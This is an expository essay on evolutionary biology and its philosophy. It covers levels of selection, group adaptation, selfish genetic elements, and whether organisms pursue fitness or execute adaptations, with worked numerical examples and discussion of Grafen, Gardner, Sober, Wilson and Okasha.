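Grafen's statement that organisms act as if maximizing inclusive fitness commits him to a claim about phenotypes, which include a bear's coat as well as its behaviour. If there is neither scope nor potential for selection, each individual's phenotype yields at least as much expected relative inclusive fitness as any feasible alternative. Otherwise, gene frequencies change in line with the same quantity.

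Grafen sometimes describes such organisms as sophisticated decision-takers. In one of his examples, an animal can eat or hide. Eating is worth 1.05 if a predator is far away and 0.84 if it is near, and hiding is worth 0.9 either way. The animal can hear only how loudly the reeds rustle. Suppose the predator is near after 80% of loud rustles and 10% of quiet ones. Eating is then worth 0.88 on average after a loud rustle and 1.03 after a quiet one, so the best strategy is to hide when the reeds are loud and eat when they are quiet. Grafen says that an animal with the best strategy acts as though it knew the probabilities and correctly revised them when it heard the reeds.

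A simple reflex that made the animal hide from loud noises would do just as well here. The proof uses the animal's genotype, the phenotype that develops from it, and the number of gametes that results in each state of nature. It includes no representation of fitness, predators or probabilities. To find out whether the animal estimates the danger, an experimenter could play it a loud rustle while the predator was in plain view but far away. An animal with only the reflex would hide anyway.

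## Which entity an adaptation belongs to

In Grafen's argument, adaptations belong to the individual organism. The sting of a worker honeybee fits this view less well than an eye does. Its barbs catch in the skin of a bear or a person, and when the bee pulls away, the sting tears out of her body and she dies. She usually has no offspring to protect, but stinging protects the colony's honey, its brood and the queen, who lays nearly all the eggs. Biologists might call the sting an adaptation of the worker or of the colony, or say that it exists for the good of the genes that build it.

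Biologists have argued about such cases under the heading "units of selection". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005), the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd argues that people who use this phrase often run four questions together:

| Question | Lloyd's term | Answer for the sting |
|---|---|---|
| What is copied? | Replicator | The genes that affect the sting, which queens and drones (the males) pass on |
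| What deals with the environment in a way that makes copying differ? | Interactor | The worker and, above all, the colony |
| What benefits in the long run? | Beneficiary | The surviving lines of gene copies, or the lineage of bees |
| What has the adaptation? | Manifestor of adaptation | The worker or the colony, depending on the theory |

When a bear attacks a honeybee colony, the death of a worker who stings it hardly changes the next generation, because she was unlikely to breed. The number of new queens and drones depends on whether the colony survives and how much honey it has left, so the colony is a more important interactor than the worker. A line of gene copies may last for millions of years, but the sting is not a trait of that line, so long-run benefit doesn't determine which entity an adaptation belongs to.

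### For the good of the group

In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that many animals restrain their own breeding so that their group does not exhaust its food. Krupp (2024), in *Three Paths Through the Levels of Selection*, credits this proposal with bringing the debate over levels of selection to life. Wynne-Edwards thought that animals had evolved ways to gauge their numbers and correct them by breeding less or driving some members out. He thought, for example, that the huge flocks starlings form at dusk help the birds judge their numbers. Groups without such restraint would ruin their food supply and die out, leaving room for groups that had it.

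A group whose members limit their breeding is vulnerable to any member that doesn't. The invented birds described earlier raise 2.4 chicks from three eggs and 2.8 from four. If the rest of a flock limited themselves to three eggs, a bird that laid four would leave 17% more chicks than its neighbours, and its descendants would spread through the flock. John Maynard Smith argued that restraint could persist only if groups were small, few animals moved between them, and groups died out quickly once selfish individuals got in.

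Later modellers found that the effectiveness of selection between groups depends partly on how new groups form. In 1978 Michael Wade pointed out that earlier models put migrants from every group into one pool and drew the founders of new groups from it at random. This mixing makes new groups alike, so selection between them has little effect. If the founders of each new group all come from one old group, differences between groups last longer, and selection between groups can be effective under a much wider range of conditions.

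Williams had another objection, which would hold even if selection between groups were common. He argued that benefiting a group, like benefiting an individual, is not enough to make a trait an adaptation. One of his examples was the earthworm, whose digestion improves the soil for everything that lives there. The worm's gut evolved because it fed individual worms, so the better soil is a side effect. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson defend this point in *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited*, although they think group selection matters far more than Williams did.

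His best-known contrast is between a herd of fleet deer and a fleet herd of deer. *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis* (Okasha and Paternotte, 2012) takes up this contrast. A herd of fleet deer moves fast only because each deer does, and each deer is fast because slower ones were more likely to be eaten. A fleet herd would be one whose speed evolved because it helped herds to survive. Evidence for that might be a division of labour in which keen-eyed deer kept watch while the fastest led wolves away from the others.

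Williams also set a stricter standard for adaptation than many biologists do. As Lloyd explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for some, an adaptation is any trait that selection directly made common, while others reserve the word for traits that show good engineering. When soot blackened English trees, dark peppered moths became more common, but dark moths already existed and no new mechanism appeared. In Darwin's finches, by contrast, repeated selection produced beaks outside the original range of variation, each suited to particular foods. Selection between groups could therefore make a trait common without giving any group the kind of organization Williams required.

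### Genes and their vehicles

Dawkins agreed with Williams about groups but did not conclude that adaptations are for the good of the organism. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), he argued that organisms are too short-lived to be what selection ultimately preserves. A deer's combination of genes is broken up among its young and disappears when the deer dies, but copies of a single gene can last for thousands of generations.

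Dawkins called anything that is copied a replicator, and later drew two distinctions. DNA in a hen's egg is a germ-line replicator, because it could have an endless line of descendants, whereas DNA in her wing is a dead end. A replicator is active if it affects its own chances of being copied, and passive if it has no effect on the body. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection*, he says that an adaptation is for the good of the active germ-line replicator. Organisms are vehicles, which he described as machines programmed to preserve and propagate the replicators inside them.

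"Selfish" here means only that genes become common when their effects lead to more copies of them. Such genes can build a self-sacrificing animal. When a honeybee worker dies from using her barbed sting, her copies of the genes for it are lost, but copies of many of them survive in the queen and her other offspring.

In 1980 the philosopher David Hull noticed that Dawkins's replicators both produced copies of themselves and influenced how many copies survived. Hull kept "replicator" for the first role and introduced "interactor" for whatever plays the second. An interactor interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, and this causes some replicators to be copied more than others. The term is more neutral than "vehicle", which implies that an entity exists for the sake of the replicators it carries. It also applies at any level, so a gene, a sperm, a deer or a colony can be an interactor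 if it meets the definition.

Lloyd thinks the most common mistake in this debate is to find an interactor at some level and infer that it has adaptations at that level. Dawkins was mostly asking what benefits in the long run. Someone could accept his answer and still hold that eyes are adaptations of animals and that the colony is the interactor when bees sting.

### A gene that spreads at its carrier's expense

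The gene's-eye view is particularly useful for explaining selfish genetic elements, which are pieces of DNA that spread by harming the animal that carries them. One example is the *t*-haplotype of house mice, a block of linked genes on one chromosome that mice usually inherit as a unit. A male with one copy should pass it to half his offspring, but typically passes it to 90% or more. The block makes substances that impair swimming in all his sperm, but it also contains a gene variant that largely protects the sperm carrying the block.

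The *t*-haplotype can severely harm its carriers. Many versions kill embryos that inherit two copies. With others, males that have two copies survive but are sterile. Even males with one copy tend to do badly when their sperm compete with another male's.

A simple model shows how far such an element can spread. Suppose that carrier males pass it to a fraction m of their offspring, carrier females pass it to half, every embryo with two copies dies, and there are no other costs. While the element is rare, a carrier father with two offspring has 1.8 carriers among them if m is 0.9, and a carrier mother has 1. The number of carriers therefore grows by about 40% per generation. It stops growing when the share of carriers among adults reaches

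1 − √((1 − m)/m)

When m is 0.9, two-thirds of adults are carriers. Both parents are carriers in four out of nine matings, and 45% of the embryos from those matings die, so the population loses a fifth of its embryos every generation. If carriers had passed the element to only half of their offspring, selection would have removed it.

Wild mice usually carry the *t*-haplotype less often than such models predict. In 1960 Lewontin and the geneticist L. C. Dunn suggested that this might be because mice breed in small groups, from which chance will often eliminate the haplotype. Lewontin also thought that selection between groups could contribute. If every male in a group inherits two copies of a version that causes sterility, the group dies out, and its copies of the haplotype are lost.

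Selection acts on the *t*-haplotype among sperm, among mice and perhaps among groups, but favours it only among sperm. The mechanism that impairs rival sperm is well suited only to spreading the *t*-haplotype. It is an adaptation, but it would be odd to call it an adaptation of the mouse. Grafen's proof assumes fair inheritance, which excludes such cases.

Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, argues that the owner of the adaptation here must be a particular piece of DNA and not an allele, which is a type with many copies. A young mammal's genes from its father may spread best if it takes more milk than is best for the spread of its genes from its mother, because the mother's other young may have different fathers. But the same allele can come from the father in one animal and from the mother in another, so only an individual copy has a parent of origin and can be on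 one side of the conflict.

### Losing in every group and still spreading

Restraint and self-sacrifice can also spread when groups differ enough. Take two groups of 100 animals. Altruists do something that helps everyone in their group, at a cost to themselves. The following numbers of offspring are invented:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Altruists | 20, leaving 1 offspring each | 80, leaving 3 each |
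| Selfish animals | 80, leaving 2 each | 20, leaving 4 each |
| Next generation | 180 | 320 |
| Share of altruists | From 20% to 11% | From 80% to 75% |

The share of altruists falls in both groups. But 260 of the 500 offspring are altruists, so their share of the whole population has risen from 50% to 52%, because the group with more altruists produces more offspring. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, and Sober (2024), in *Units of Selection*, treats it as the key to how selection can make altruism more common.

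The Price equation can separate the two effects. If parents pass on their type exactly, then

w̄ × change in p = Cov(group's average w, group's average p) + average of Cov(w, p) within groups

where p is 1 for an altruist and 0 for a selfish animal, w is the number of offspring and w̄ is the population's average of 2.5. The covariance between groups is 0.21, and the average covariance within groups is −0.16. Their sum is 0.05, and dividing this by 2.5 gives the increase of 0.02. Many biologists call the first term group selection and the second individual selection.

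The increase would last only if altruists kept ending up in groups with other altruists, as they do when relatives live together. It would end if the groups stayed apart, because the share of altruists in each group would keep falling. It would also end if the animals mixed and formed large new groups at random, since every group would then have about the same share of altruists.

An altruist in this population leaves 2.6 offspring on average, and a selfish animal leaves 2.4. These averages correctly predict which type will spread, but they hide two opposing processes, much as the net force on an object hides the separate forces acting on it. In their 1998 book *Unto Others*, Sober and Wilson called it the averaging fallacy to conclude from such averages that altruists are simply fitter individuals and that individual selection explains their spread.

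*Pluralism, realism and the units of selection* (Boucher 2020) describes a reply by the philosophers Kim Sterelny and Paul Griffiths, who thought that only crude versions of individualism make this mistake. They imagined beavers that vary in how willing they are to help build dams. A beaver's fitness depends on both the company it lives in and its own role there. The fittest beaver is an idler among builders, followed by a builder among builders, an idler among idlers, and a builder among idlers. The animals in the table have the same ranking, with 4, 3, 2 and 1 offspring. Since the best and worst positions are rare, most altruists do better than most selfish animals. This account includes both processes, but it treats the group as part of each individual's surroundings.

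Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. In any one group an altruist leaves one offspring fewer than a selfish animal, so the cost is 1. Raising the share of altruists in a group from 20% to 80% gives every member two more offspring. At that rate, going from none to all would give each member 3.33 more, which is the benefit. The average altruist lives in a group that is 68% altruist, and the average selfish animal in one that is 32% altruist. The difference, 0.36, is used as relatedness. Relatedness times benefit is 1.2, which exceeds the cost by 0.2, the same as the difference between the altruists' average of 2.6 offspring and the selfish animals' average of 2.4.

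### Hens selected by the cage

Poultry breeding offers some of the clearest evidence that selection between groups can work. Hens in crowded cages peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers often trim their beaks to limit the damage. A breeder who keeps the best layer from each cage may be choosing a hen that does well by bullying the others.

Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, describes an experiment that began in 1982 with White Leghorn hens. Muir housed the daughters of each sire together in a cage and then selected or rejected the whole family. The results over a year of laying changed as follows:

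| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per 100 living hens per day | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen originally housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the improvement in survival had occurred by the third generation. Better survival accounts for more than half of the extra eggs. If hens had lived for 348 days but kept laying at the old rate, each would have produced about 180 eggs.

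Unselected hens, which Muir kept one to a cage, had a mortality of 9.1% in the sixth generation, so the selected hens survived about as well together as unselected hens did alone. The experiment would have been stronger with unselected hens in shared cages every year, because other conditions may also have changed between generations. But a fall from 68% to 8.8% is so large that such changes are unlikely to explain all of it.

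The cage-mates were sisters or half-sisters, so kin selection describes the result as well as group selection does. A breeder also did the selecting, and predators and hard winters do not sort wild birds so neatly by family. Muir's results show that heritable differences between groups can respond very quickly to selection, but not that wild groups often experience this kind of selection.

### When a group counts as a maximizing agent

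Groups can be interactors, but Gardner and Grafen argued in *Capturing the superorganism* (2009) that group selection does not necessarily give groups their own adaptations. They used "group selection" for the part of a change in gene frequencies that comes from differences between groups. Group adaptation, in their usage, also requires selection to act as if the group were trying to maximize its own reproductive success.

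They tested this by replacing the individual with the group in Grafen's links between selection and optimization. The maximand is the group's expected number of offspring per member. In their version there are six links, and the number that holds depends on the kind of group:

- All six hold if the members of each group are genetically identical. No gene can then spread at the expense of other genes in the same group.
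- Four hold if the members differ genetically but something gives them all the same expected reproductive success, which Gardner and Grafen call full repression of competition.
- None holds if members differ genetically and can compete.

The altruists show why the links fail when members of a group can compete. With the same costs and benefits, a group of only altruists would average 3.67 offspring per member, more than a group of any other composition. If every group were like this, every group would be optimal. Yet a single selfish mutant would leave 4.67 offspring, so selfishness would spread and lower its group's average. Selection in this population therefore does not act as if to maximize the group's success, even though there is group selection.

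Full repression of competition has a different limitation, which is that groups can remain short of their optimum. For example, a nest might contain ten wasps that always reproduce equally, and might do better if at least half of them carried a new allele. A single mutant makes no difference to the nest, so the allele does not spread while it is rare, and every nest stays equally far from the optimum. Clonal groups avoid this obstacle because a mutant founder produces a whole nest of mutants.

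Honeybees come close to full repression. Workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males. Other workers eat most of these eggs, which biologists call policing. Gardner and Grafen think policing leaves so little competition inside the colony that most colony-level traits can be understood as serving the colony. By this standard the sting is a good candidate for a group adaptation.

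Policing is a cause of group adaptation rather than an example of it, because the colony becomes a maximizing unit only once something has suppressed competition within it. Policing therefore needs another explanation, and relatedness provides one. If a queen has mated equally with ten males, a worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 0.25, but her average relatedness to other workers' sons is only 0.15. A worker who eats other workers' eggs therefore favours her closer relatives.

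Sterility is neither sufficient nor necessary for group adaptation. Sterile workers can still be in conflict with their queen over the ratio of males to females the colony raises, because workers and queens differ in how closely they are related to each sex. A clonal group can have adaptations even if all its members breed.

The 2009 model treated group members as interchangeable, which does not suit a colony with a queen. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) extended it to colonies in which one queen does all the breeding and the workers are completely sterile. All six links hold whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine what the colony does. If the workers' genes matter, however, the queen must be at least slightly related to the workers, because otherwise nobody passes on the workers' genes and selection cannot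 act on their contribution.

Twyman and Gardner also changed the test for whether an improvement can spread. They introduced whole variant colonies, as might happen when a colony migrates in, instead of scattered variant individuals. They suggest that this could restore the missing links for groups with repressed competition. It would help the ten wasps, since a nest with enough mutants would be present from the start. But this assumes that the right combination has already come together, which was the original difficulty.

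Few real colonies meet the model's conditions. Only some stingless bees and ants are known to have a single queen who fully monopolizes reproduction. Workers in many other species can lay male eggs, and ant colonies often have several queens. If the model allows competition within the colony, all six links fail. Gardner and Grafen reply that biologists treat individuals as maximizers too, even though no species has perfectly fair inheritance, and that a small amount of internal competition may not matter.

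### The multilevel theorists' objection

Sober and Wilson object that in Gardner and Grafen's inclusive fitness framework, an individual always counts as the owner of adaptations, however strong selection between groups has been. Suppose every group is either entirely altruistic or entirely selfish, and the altruistic groups take over. Fitness does not differ within any group, so by the usual definition there is no individual selection. Altruism still counts as an adaptation of the individual in this framework, because it maximizes inclusive fitness.

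They say this violates what they call Williams' Principle, that adaptation at a level requires selection at that level. Their alternative defines the group optimum and the individual optimum in the same way, each as the mix of traits that would evolve if selection acted only at that level. A population that ends up all or nearly all altruist has a group adaptation, one that ends up selfish has an individual adaptation, and one in between is a compromise. So on their account too, group selection is not enough for group adaptation, because individual selection may overwhelm it.

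The dispute is over how Gardner and Grafen separate the target of selection from the function of an adaptation. Selection favours individuals with more offspring, but they hold that the resulting adaptations serve inclusive fitness. This usage is consistent, but Sober and Wilson are right that it has a drawback. The label "individual adaptation" then applies to every adaptation in their examples, so it no longer distinguishes behaviour that spread because an animal outcompeted its neighbours from behaviour that spread because it helped them. The usage also makes the sting an adaptation of the worker as well as of the colony.

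Gardner accepts that an adaptation can belong to two entities at once. A white blood cell that engulfs a bacterium can be seen as a cell maximizing its inclusive fitness or as part of the body's response to infection. Because the cells are clones, both views predict the same behaviour, and Gardner considers them equally valid for science. He applies the same reasoning to clonal herds of deer and rejects Okasha's view that their speed could only be an adaptation of the individual deer.

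### Fact or bookkeeping

If two descriptions always make the same predictions, choosing between them may be only a matter of convention. Dawkins took roughly this view of genes and organisms, though not of groups, in 1982, when he wrote that describing selection in terms of either was "equally correct". Sterelny and Philip Kitcher went further in 1988, denying both that there is a single correct way to divide the causes of selection and that targets of selection exist. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould answered that gene frequencies record the results of selection, while the organisms or groups that live and die are its causes.

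Sober and Okasha approach the question through the mathematics of group selection. Suppose that fast zebras survive better than slow ones, however fast the rest of their herd is, and that each herd happens to be either all fast or all slow. The Price equation attributes all of the resulting change in speed to differences between herds. That seems wrong, because a zebra's speed helps only that zebra.

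Contextual analysis, which Okasha's 2006 book judged better in most cases, avoids this result. It estimates how an animal's fitness depends on its own trait and, separately, on the average trait of its group. For the altruists the equation is

offspring = 1.33 − 1 (for an altruist) + 3.33 × share of altruists in the group

The group's effect is large. For the zebras it would be zero, so there would be no group selection. But contextual analysis has its own awkward consequence, which is that group selection can occur with only one group.

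Sober and Wilson keep the simpler definition and answer that the herds are not groups in the relevant sense. A collection of animals is a group with respect to a trait only if one member's trait affects the fitness of the others. Zebras in a herd might form a group with respect to keeping watch but not running. In *Reply to Sober and Waters* (2010), Okasha agreed with many of his critics' points. On the zebras, at least, both approaches can reach the same causal verdict. A biologist could test it by moving a fast zebra into a slow herd and seeing whether it escaped lions as often as before. The same test would apply to Gardner's clonal deer. Two views of a clonal herd may predict the same running speed and still differ about whom the speed helps.

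Sober and Wilson nevertheless describe themselves as pluralists. They say that inclusive fitness theory, the gene's-eye view and group selection are different perspectives on the same process, but also that whether group selection occurred is a matter of fact. Boucher argues that these positions are inconsistent, because Sober and Wilson reject individualist accounts of altruism for hiding the real causes and so do not treat all perspectives as equal. He makes a similar complaint about Sterelny and Griffiths, who allowed a choice of perspectives for beavers but not for superorganisms. He concludes that one must be either a realist or a pluralist about units of selection, but does not say which.

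Others do choose, including the philosopher Pierrick Bourrat. He argues that when researchers compare the fitness of individuals and collectives in the same environment over the same period, selection of collectives is a by-product of selection of individuals, so selection at the two levels is one process described in two ways. Lloyd (2005), in *Why the Gene Will Not Return*, argues against pluralism by denying that its defenders have independent causal accounts at the level of genes. The sickle-cell allele makes her doubt plausible, because a geneticist can assign it a fitness only after working out how people with one or two copies fare against malaria and anaemia.

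Krupp thinks the correct level for each trait is the one at which its direct causes and effects lie. He compares adaptations with a thermostat. Turning on the heating may strain the electrical grid, but the thermostat responds to temperature, and regulating temperature is its function. Likewise, everything that selection favours eventually affects the copying of genes, so we cannot use that effect to distinguish an adaptation for feeding relatives from one for poisoning rivals.

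Krupp's proposal handles the zebras well and the altruists less well. Everyone agrees that an altruist leaves fewer offspring than its neighbours and that living among altruists is good for any animal. Whether to call the second fact an effect of the group or of the individual's social surroundings does seem to be only a choice of description, since no experiment would come out differently. But an experiment could test who is helped. A researcher could remove the stings from some of the workers in a honeybee colony before a raid. If the disarmed workers and their brood fared as well as everyone else in that colony, and colonies with fewer armed workers lost more honey, then the sting would protect the colony as a whole, whichever entity a biologist said it belonged to.

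## Organisms that carry out adaptations without pursuing fitness

Grafen's formal argument that organisms act as if maximizing inclusive fitness leaves open what goes on inside them. The anthropologist Donald Symons and the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued that organisms do not pursue fitness. In their terms, a fitness-maximizer would work out which available action would most increase its inclusive fitness and take it. They described organisms instead as adaptation-executers, which run mechanisms that served their ancestors' fitness, whether or not those mechanisms still do. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, gives the example of the human taste for sugar, which helped our ancestors but can now harm us.

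Some behavioural ecologists disagreed. In 1988 Robin Dunbar suggested that the variety of social systems within a species could come from a single rule, such as rearing as many offspring to maturity as possible. Symons compared this idea to a chess program containing only the instruction "win".

### Why the old environment cannot tell them apart

Suppose that sweet fruit was nourishing for thousands of generations. An animal that ate whatever tasted sweet would have eaten much the same fruit as one that calculated each meal's effect on its fitness, so nobody could have told them apart by watching them in that environment. Saccharin could distinguish them because it is sweet but has no food value. An animal that knew this and cared only about fitness would have no reason to eat it. Symons therefore regards new environments as natural experiments.

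Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, discuss one such experiment. People usually feel little sexual interest in anyone they lived with closely in early childhood. In ancestral groups these companions were often siblings, so the cue of a shared childhood helped people avoid inbreeding. Israeli kibbutzim, however, raised unrelated children together in small groups, and these children showed little sexual interest in one another as adults.

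A changed environment can also mislead a fitness-maximizer by giving it false beliefs. Evidence against a fitness goal is therefore strongest when individuals have the relevant information and still follow the old cue, as in the kibbutz case, where the children knew that they were not siblings.

Tooby and Cosmides also argue that no mechanism could maximize fitness in every possible environment. An animal cannot observe the future effects of its actions on its fitness, so it has to rely on present cues. A cue is informative only if it predicts a particular outcome, and the link between them can change. Sharing a nursery once indicated that children were kin, but in a kibbutz it indicated that they were unrelated. Across all possible environments, any cue could accompany any outcome, so a mechanism built for all of them could do no better than chance.

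This rules out a universal maximizer, but not an animal that wants descendants and is fairly good at getting them where it lives. A few people do have that goal, but whether people or other animals generally have it is an empirical question.

### How long a dung fly should mate

Male yellow dung flies mate for close to the calculated optimal time. They wait around fresh cowpats, where females arrive to lay eggs. Nearly all females already carry sperm from earlier matings, but a new male's sperm displaces much of it, and the last male to mate fertilizes about 80% of the eggs on average. Mating for longer lets a male fertilize more eggs, with diminishing returns, but delays his search for another female.

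In *Evolutionary insight from a humble fly*, Simmons, Parker and Hosken (2020) review attempts to calculate the best compromise in mating duration, which Geoff Parker began in the 1970s. Researchers interrupted matings to measure how the share of eggs a male fertilized rose with mating time. They used field data to estimate how long a male spends finding a female and guarding her while she lays. The best duration is the one at which a male fertilizes the most eggs per minute over the cycle of searching, mating and guarding.

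For example, suppose that searching and guarding take 160 minutes, that a female has 100 eggs, and that every 20 minutes of mating secures 70% of the eggs the male has not yet secured. These numbers are invented:

| Minutes spent mating | Eggs fertilized | Length of cycle in minutes | Eggs per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 | 180 | 23.3 |
| 40 | 91 | 200 | 27.3 |
| 60 | 97.3 | 220 | 26.5 |

The exact optimum here is about 43 minutes. It follows from the marginal value theorem, which ecologists first developed for foraging. Under the theorem, an animal should leave when its rate of gain drops to its average rate over the whole cycle. With real measurements, the predicted mating time for dung flies was 42 minutes, and they mate for about 36. The difference may matter little, because the rate changes slowly near its peak. In the invented example, stopping six minutes early would reduce a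 male's eggs per hour by less than 1%.

The model also explains why small males mate for longer. They transfer sperm more slowly and take longer to find and keep a female. But biologists, not the males, do the calculation, as in Dennett's example of the bird that lays four eggs. Males stay longer with larger females, which carry more eggs, and Simmons and colleagues think the males respond to a female's size and not directly to her eggs. A male that takes over a female while she is laying may judge how many eggs remain by how swollen her abdomen is.

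About 3% of the female dung flies that arrive are virgins. A male has no rival sperm to displace in a virgin, so his best mating time would be only about 11 minutes, but males mate with virgins for as long as with other females. They may be unable to tell the difference, in which case a fitness-maximizer would make the same mistake. The flies therefore show how well a few cues can work in the usual environment, but they don't settle whether flies have fitness as a goal.

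### Bills, bottles and burned forests

Experimenters can identify an animal's cues by exaggerating them. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that herring gull chicks, which peck at a parent's bill to get food, pecked more at a thin red rod with three white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. He also gave an oystercatcher, a shorebird, a choice between its own egg and a giant artificial one, and it tried to sit on the giant egg. Biologists call an object that provokes a stronger response than the natural one a supernormal stimulus. The chicks were responding to colour, shape and contrast, and the oystercatcher to size. Oystercatchers did not normally encounter giant eggs, so selection did little to limit the size they preferred.

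A discarded object can have the same effect by accident. The biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz noticed male jewel beetles trying to mate with beer bottles in Western Australia. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) reports that they then placed four bottles on open ground. Within half an hour, two of the bottles had attracted beetles. Six males mounted the bottles, and each stayed until the researchers removed it. One male stayed on a bottle while ants bit its genitals.

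National Geographic's *Jewel beetle's misplaced affection has deadly consequences* adds that the females are larger than the males and cannot fly. A flying male therefore looks for something large on the ground, and the bottles were also brown, shiny and dimpled, like a female's wing covers. Gwynne and Rentz did not measure how many offspring the males lost through this behaviour.

Olive-sided flycatchers are songbirds that often nest in burned forest. In a 2007 study in Montana, Bruce Robertson and Richard Hutto found that the birds preferred forest where loggers had removed some of the trees to burned forest, but their nests in the logged forest were only about half as successful. Logging had apparently created the open forest with scattered tall trees that the birds use as a cue for choosing where to nest, without making it as good a place to raise chicks. Biologists call this an evolutionary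 trap, because a cue that used to lead animals to a good choice now leads them to a worse one, even though a better one is available.

The flycatchers may have had no way of knowing that their nests would fail, so a bird that wanted as many chicks as possible could have made the same mistake. The trap shows which cue guided their choice of habitat, but we would need further tests to learn what they wanted, such as checking whether repeated failure led them to move.

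### Do people seek genetic fitness?

People usually know how to have more children. Symons points out that most people in industrial societies deliberately have far fewer than they could, although they know couples of ordinary means who have large families. Tooby and Cosmides mention the Hutterites, a North American religious community that averaged more than ten children per family, but few outsiders tried to copy them. Many people also use contraception to have sex without having children.

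Sperm donation can give a man several genetic children while taking little of his time and requiring no child-rearing. If men mainly wanted genetic descendants, many would pay to donate, but clinics often have to pay or compensate donors. (Egg donation is weaker evidence because it involves hormone injections and a medical procedure.) Some men may refuse to donate because they would feel responsible for children they never met. This is a good reason, but it concerns the children's welfare and the man's relationship to them, not the number of copies of his genes.

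Low birth rates alone are less conclusive, because some people are infertile, cannot find a partner or cannot afford a larger home. Surveys in rich countries often find that people want more children than they have, but the number they want is commonly about two, well below what many could raise.

One reply is that small families might produce more descendants in the long run, because parents can invest more in each child. Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested this in 2012 with records of about 14,000 people born in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and their descendants. Children from smaller families did better at school and earned more as adults, but their parents did not end up with more descendants. In that population, at least, limiting family size improved the descendants' social position but reduced genetic fitness.

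Tooby himself made the simplest reply: farming peoples cannot have behaved too maladaptively, since there are so many more humans now than before agriculture. Tooby and Cosmides estimate that the population grew from five million to five billion over 10,000 years. They answer that this growth combines the effects of many mechanisms. Better food production and medicine could account for it even if most other behaviour no longer increased fitness. People can also grow food because they are hungry, and treat a sick child because they love the child.

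The growth is also slower than it sounds. Assuming 25-year generations, a thousandfold increase over 400 generations requires only about 1.7% growth per generation, or 2.03 surviving children per couple. Disease and hunger killed many children for most of that time, so the low average is not evidence that parents wanted small families, nor is it evidence that they were maximizing their fitness.

People still have many motives connected with reproduction. They desire sex, fall in love, become jealous, and make large sacrifices for their children and other relatives. Many want children very much, and some undergo years of fertility treatment. Selection probably shaped much of this, even though people also use contraception. But these motives are directed at particular things, such as a partner or a child, rather than at fitness. Parents can love an adopted child as their own, and few who love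 their children would trade them for a larger number of genetic descendants.

Tooby and Cosmides discuss Paul Turke and Patricia Draper's suggestion about why prosperous people have so few children. Women may have evolved to judge whether they can support another child partly by how many relatives live nearby to help. A well-paid woman who lives far from her family would then feel poorer than she is. Tooby and Cosmides call the idea promising, but it is a hypothesis about which cue women use, and other explanations of low fertility do not depend on it.

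### Pursuing food without pursuing fitness

The term "adaptation-executer" can suggest that animals only follow fixed routines, and some do, at least some of the time. When an egg rolls out of a greylag goose's nest, the goose reaches her bill over it and draws it back. Konrad Lorenz and Tinbergen found in 1938 that if they removed the egg partway through, she often continued the movement back to the nest with nothing under her bill.

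Other behaviour depends on what the animal expects to get. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then fed some of the rats pellets away from the lever and made them ill afterwards, so that these rats came to dislike the pellets. When given the lever again, these rats pressed it less than rats that had not learned to associate the pellets with illness. The lever delivered nothing during this test, so the rats could not have been reacting to fresh pellets. They seem to have remembered what the lever produced and no longer wanted it. Adams found that after much longer training, rats kept pressing even when they had learned to dislike the pellets. An action can therefore begin as the pursuit of a goal and become a habit.

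Selection can favour both reflexes and such flexible pursuit of goals because they increased fitness in the past. Tooby and Cosmides accept that people can plan, but argue that people plan to achieve intermediate goals, such as a good diet or sex, that used to correlate with fitness.

Flexible planning can even damage fitness if the goal no longer serves it. Symons cites the anthropologist Robert Bailey's observations of the Efe, hunter-gatherers in the Ituri Forest of central Africa, to whom tobacco and cannabis had recently been introduced. Some Efe walked four and a half hours to a village, worked for two hours and walked back the same day to earn a 12-hour supply. Smoking badly harmed their health. Heavy smokers also passed up chances to earn food and goods, and poorer men were less likely to obtain wives. The smokers put considerable skill and effort into pursuing the drug's effect rather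 than fitness.

Even "food" may be too broad a description of what an animal wants. Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby found in 1950 that hungry rats would learn to run for a saccharin solution that did not nourish them. Those rats seem to have wanted a sweet taste.

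## Whether organisms are agents or only treated as agents

A rat that runs for saccharin seems to want something, even if it does not want descendants. Biologists also write that bacteria seek food, cacti defend themselves with spines and genes compete, although none of these has a brain. Some philosophers and biologists think every organism, including a bacterium, really is an agent with goals. Others think biologists only treat organisms as agents, because this helps them work out what traits are for.

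### Treating organisms or selection as agents

Okasha uses the term "agential thinking" for describing organisms, genes, groups or selection itself in terms of goals, interests and strategies. His book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) distinguishes two types. In type 1, the supposed agent is something that evolved, such as a cactus that grows spines to keep animals from eating it. In type 2, the supposed agent is natural selection itself, as when Dennett writes about Mother Nature.

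Treating organisms as agents does not imply treating selection as an agent, or the reverse. In the prisoner's dilemma model, a biologist can treat each organism as an agent trying to have offspring, but it is hard to say what goal selection could have had in driving mean fitness to its minimum. In the sickle-cell model, selection looks like an agent that maximizes mean fitness, but most individuals do not have the best phenotype.

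Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, agrees with Okasha that treating selection as an agent probably does more harm than good, because it suggests that evolution is heading somewhere. Treating organisms as agents is often useful, and Okasha tries to explain why.

### Unity of purpose

Okasha's explanation is that organisms usually have unity of purpose. This means that an organism's traits evolved because they contributed to a single goal, its fitness, and so they work together. He compares this with using people's beliefs and desires to explain what they do, which works only if those beliefs and desires fit together reasonably well.

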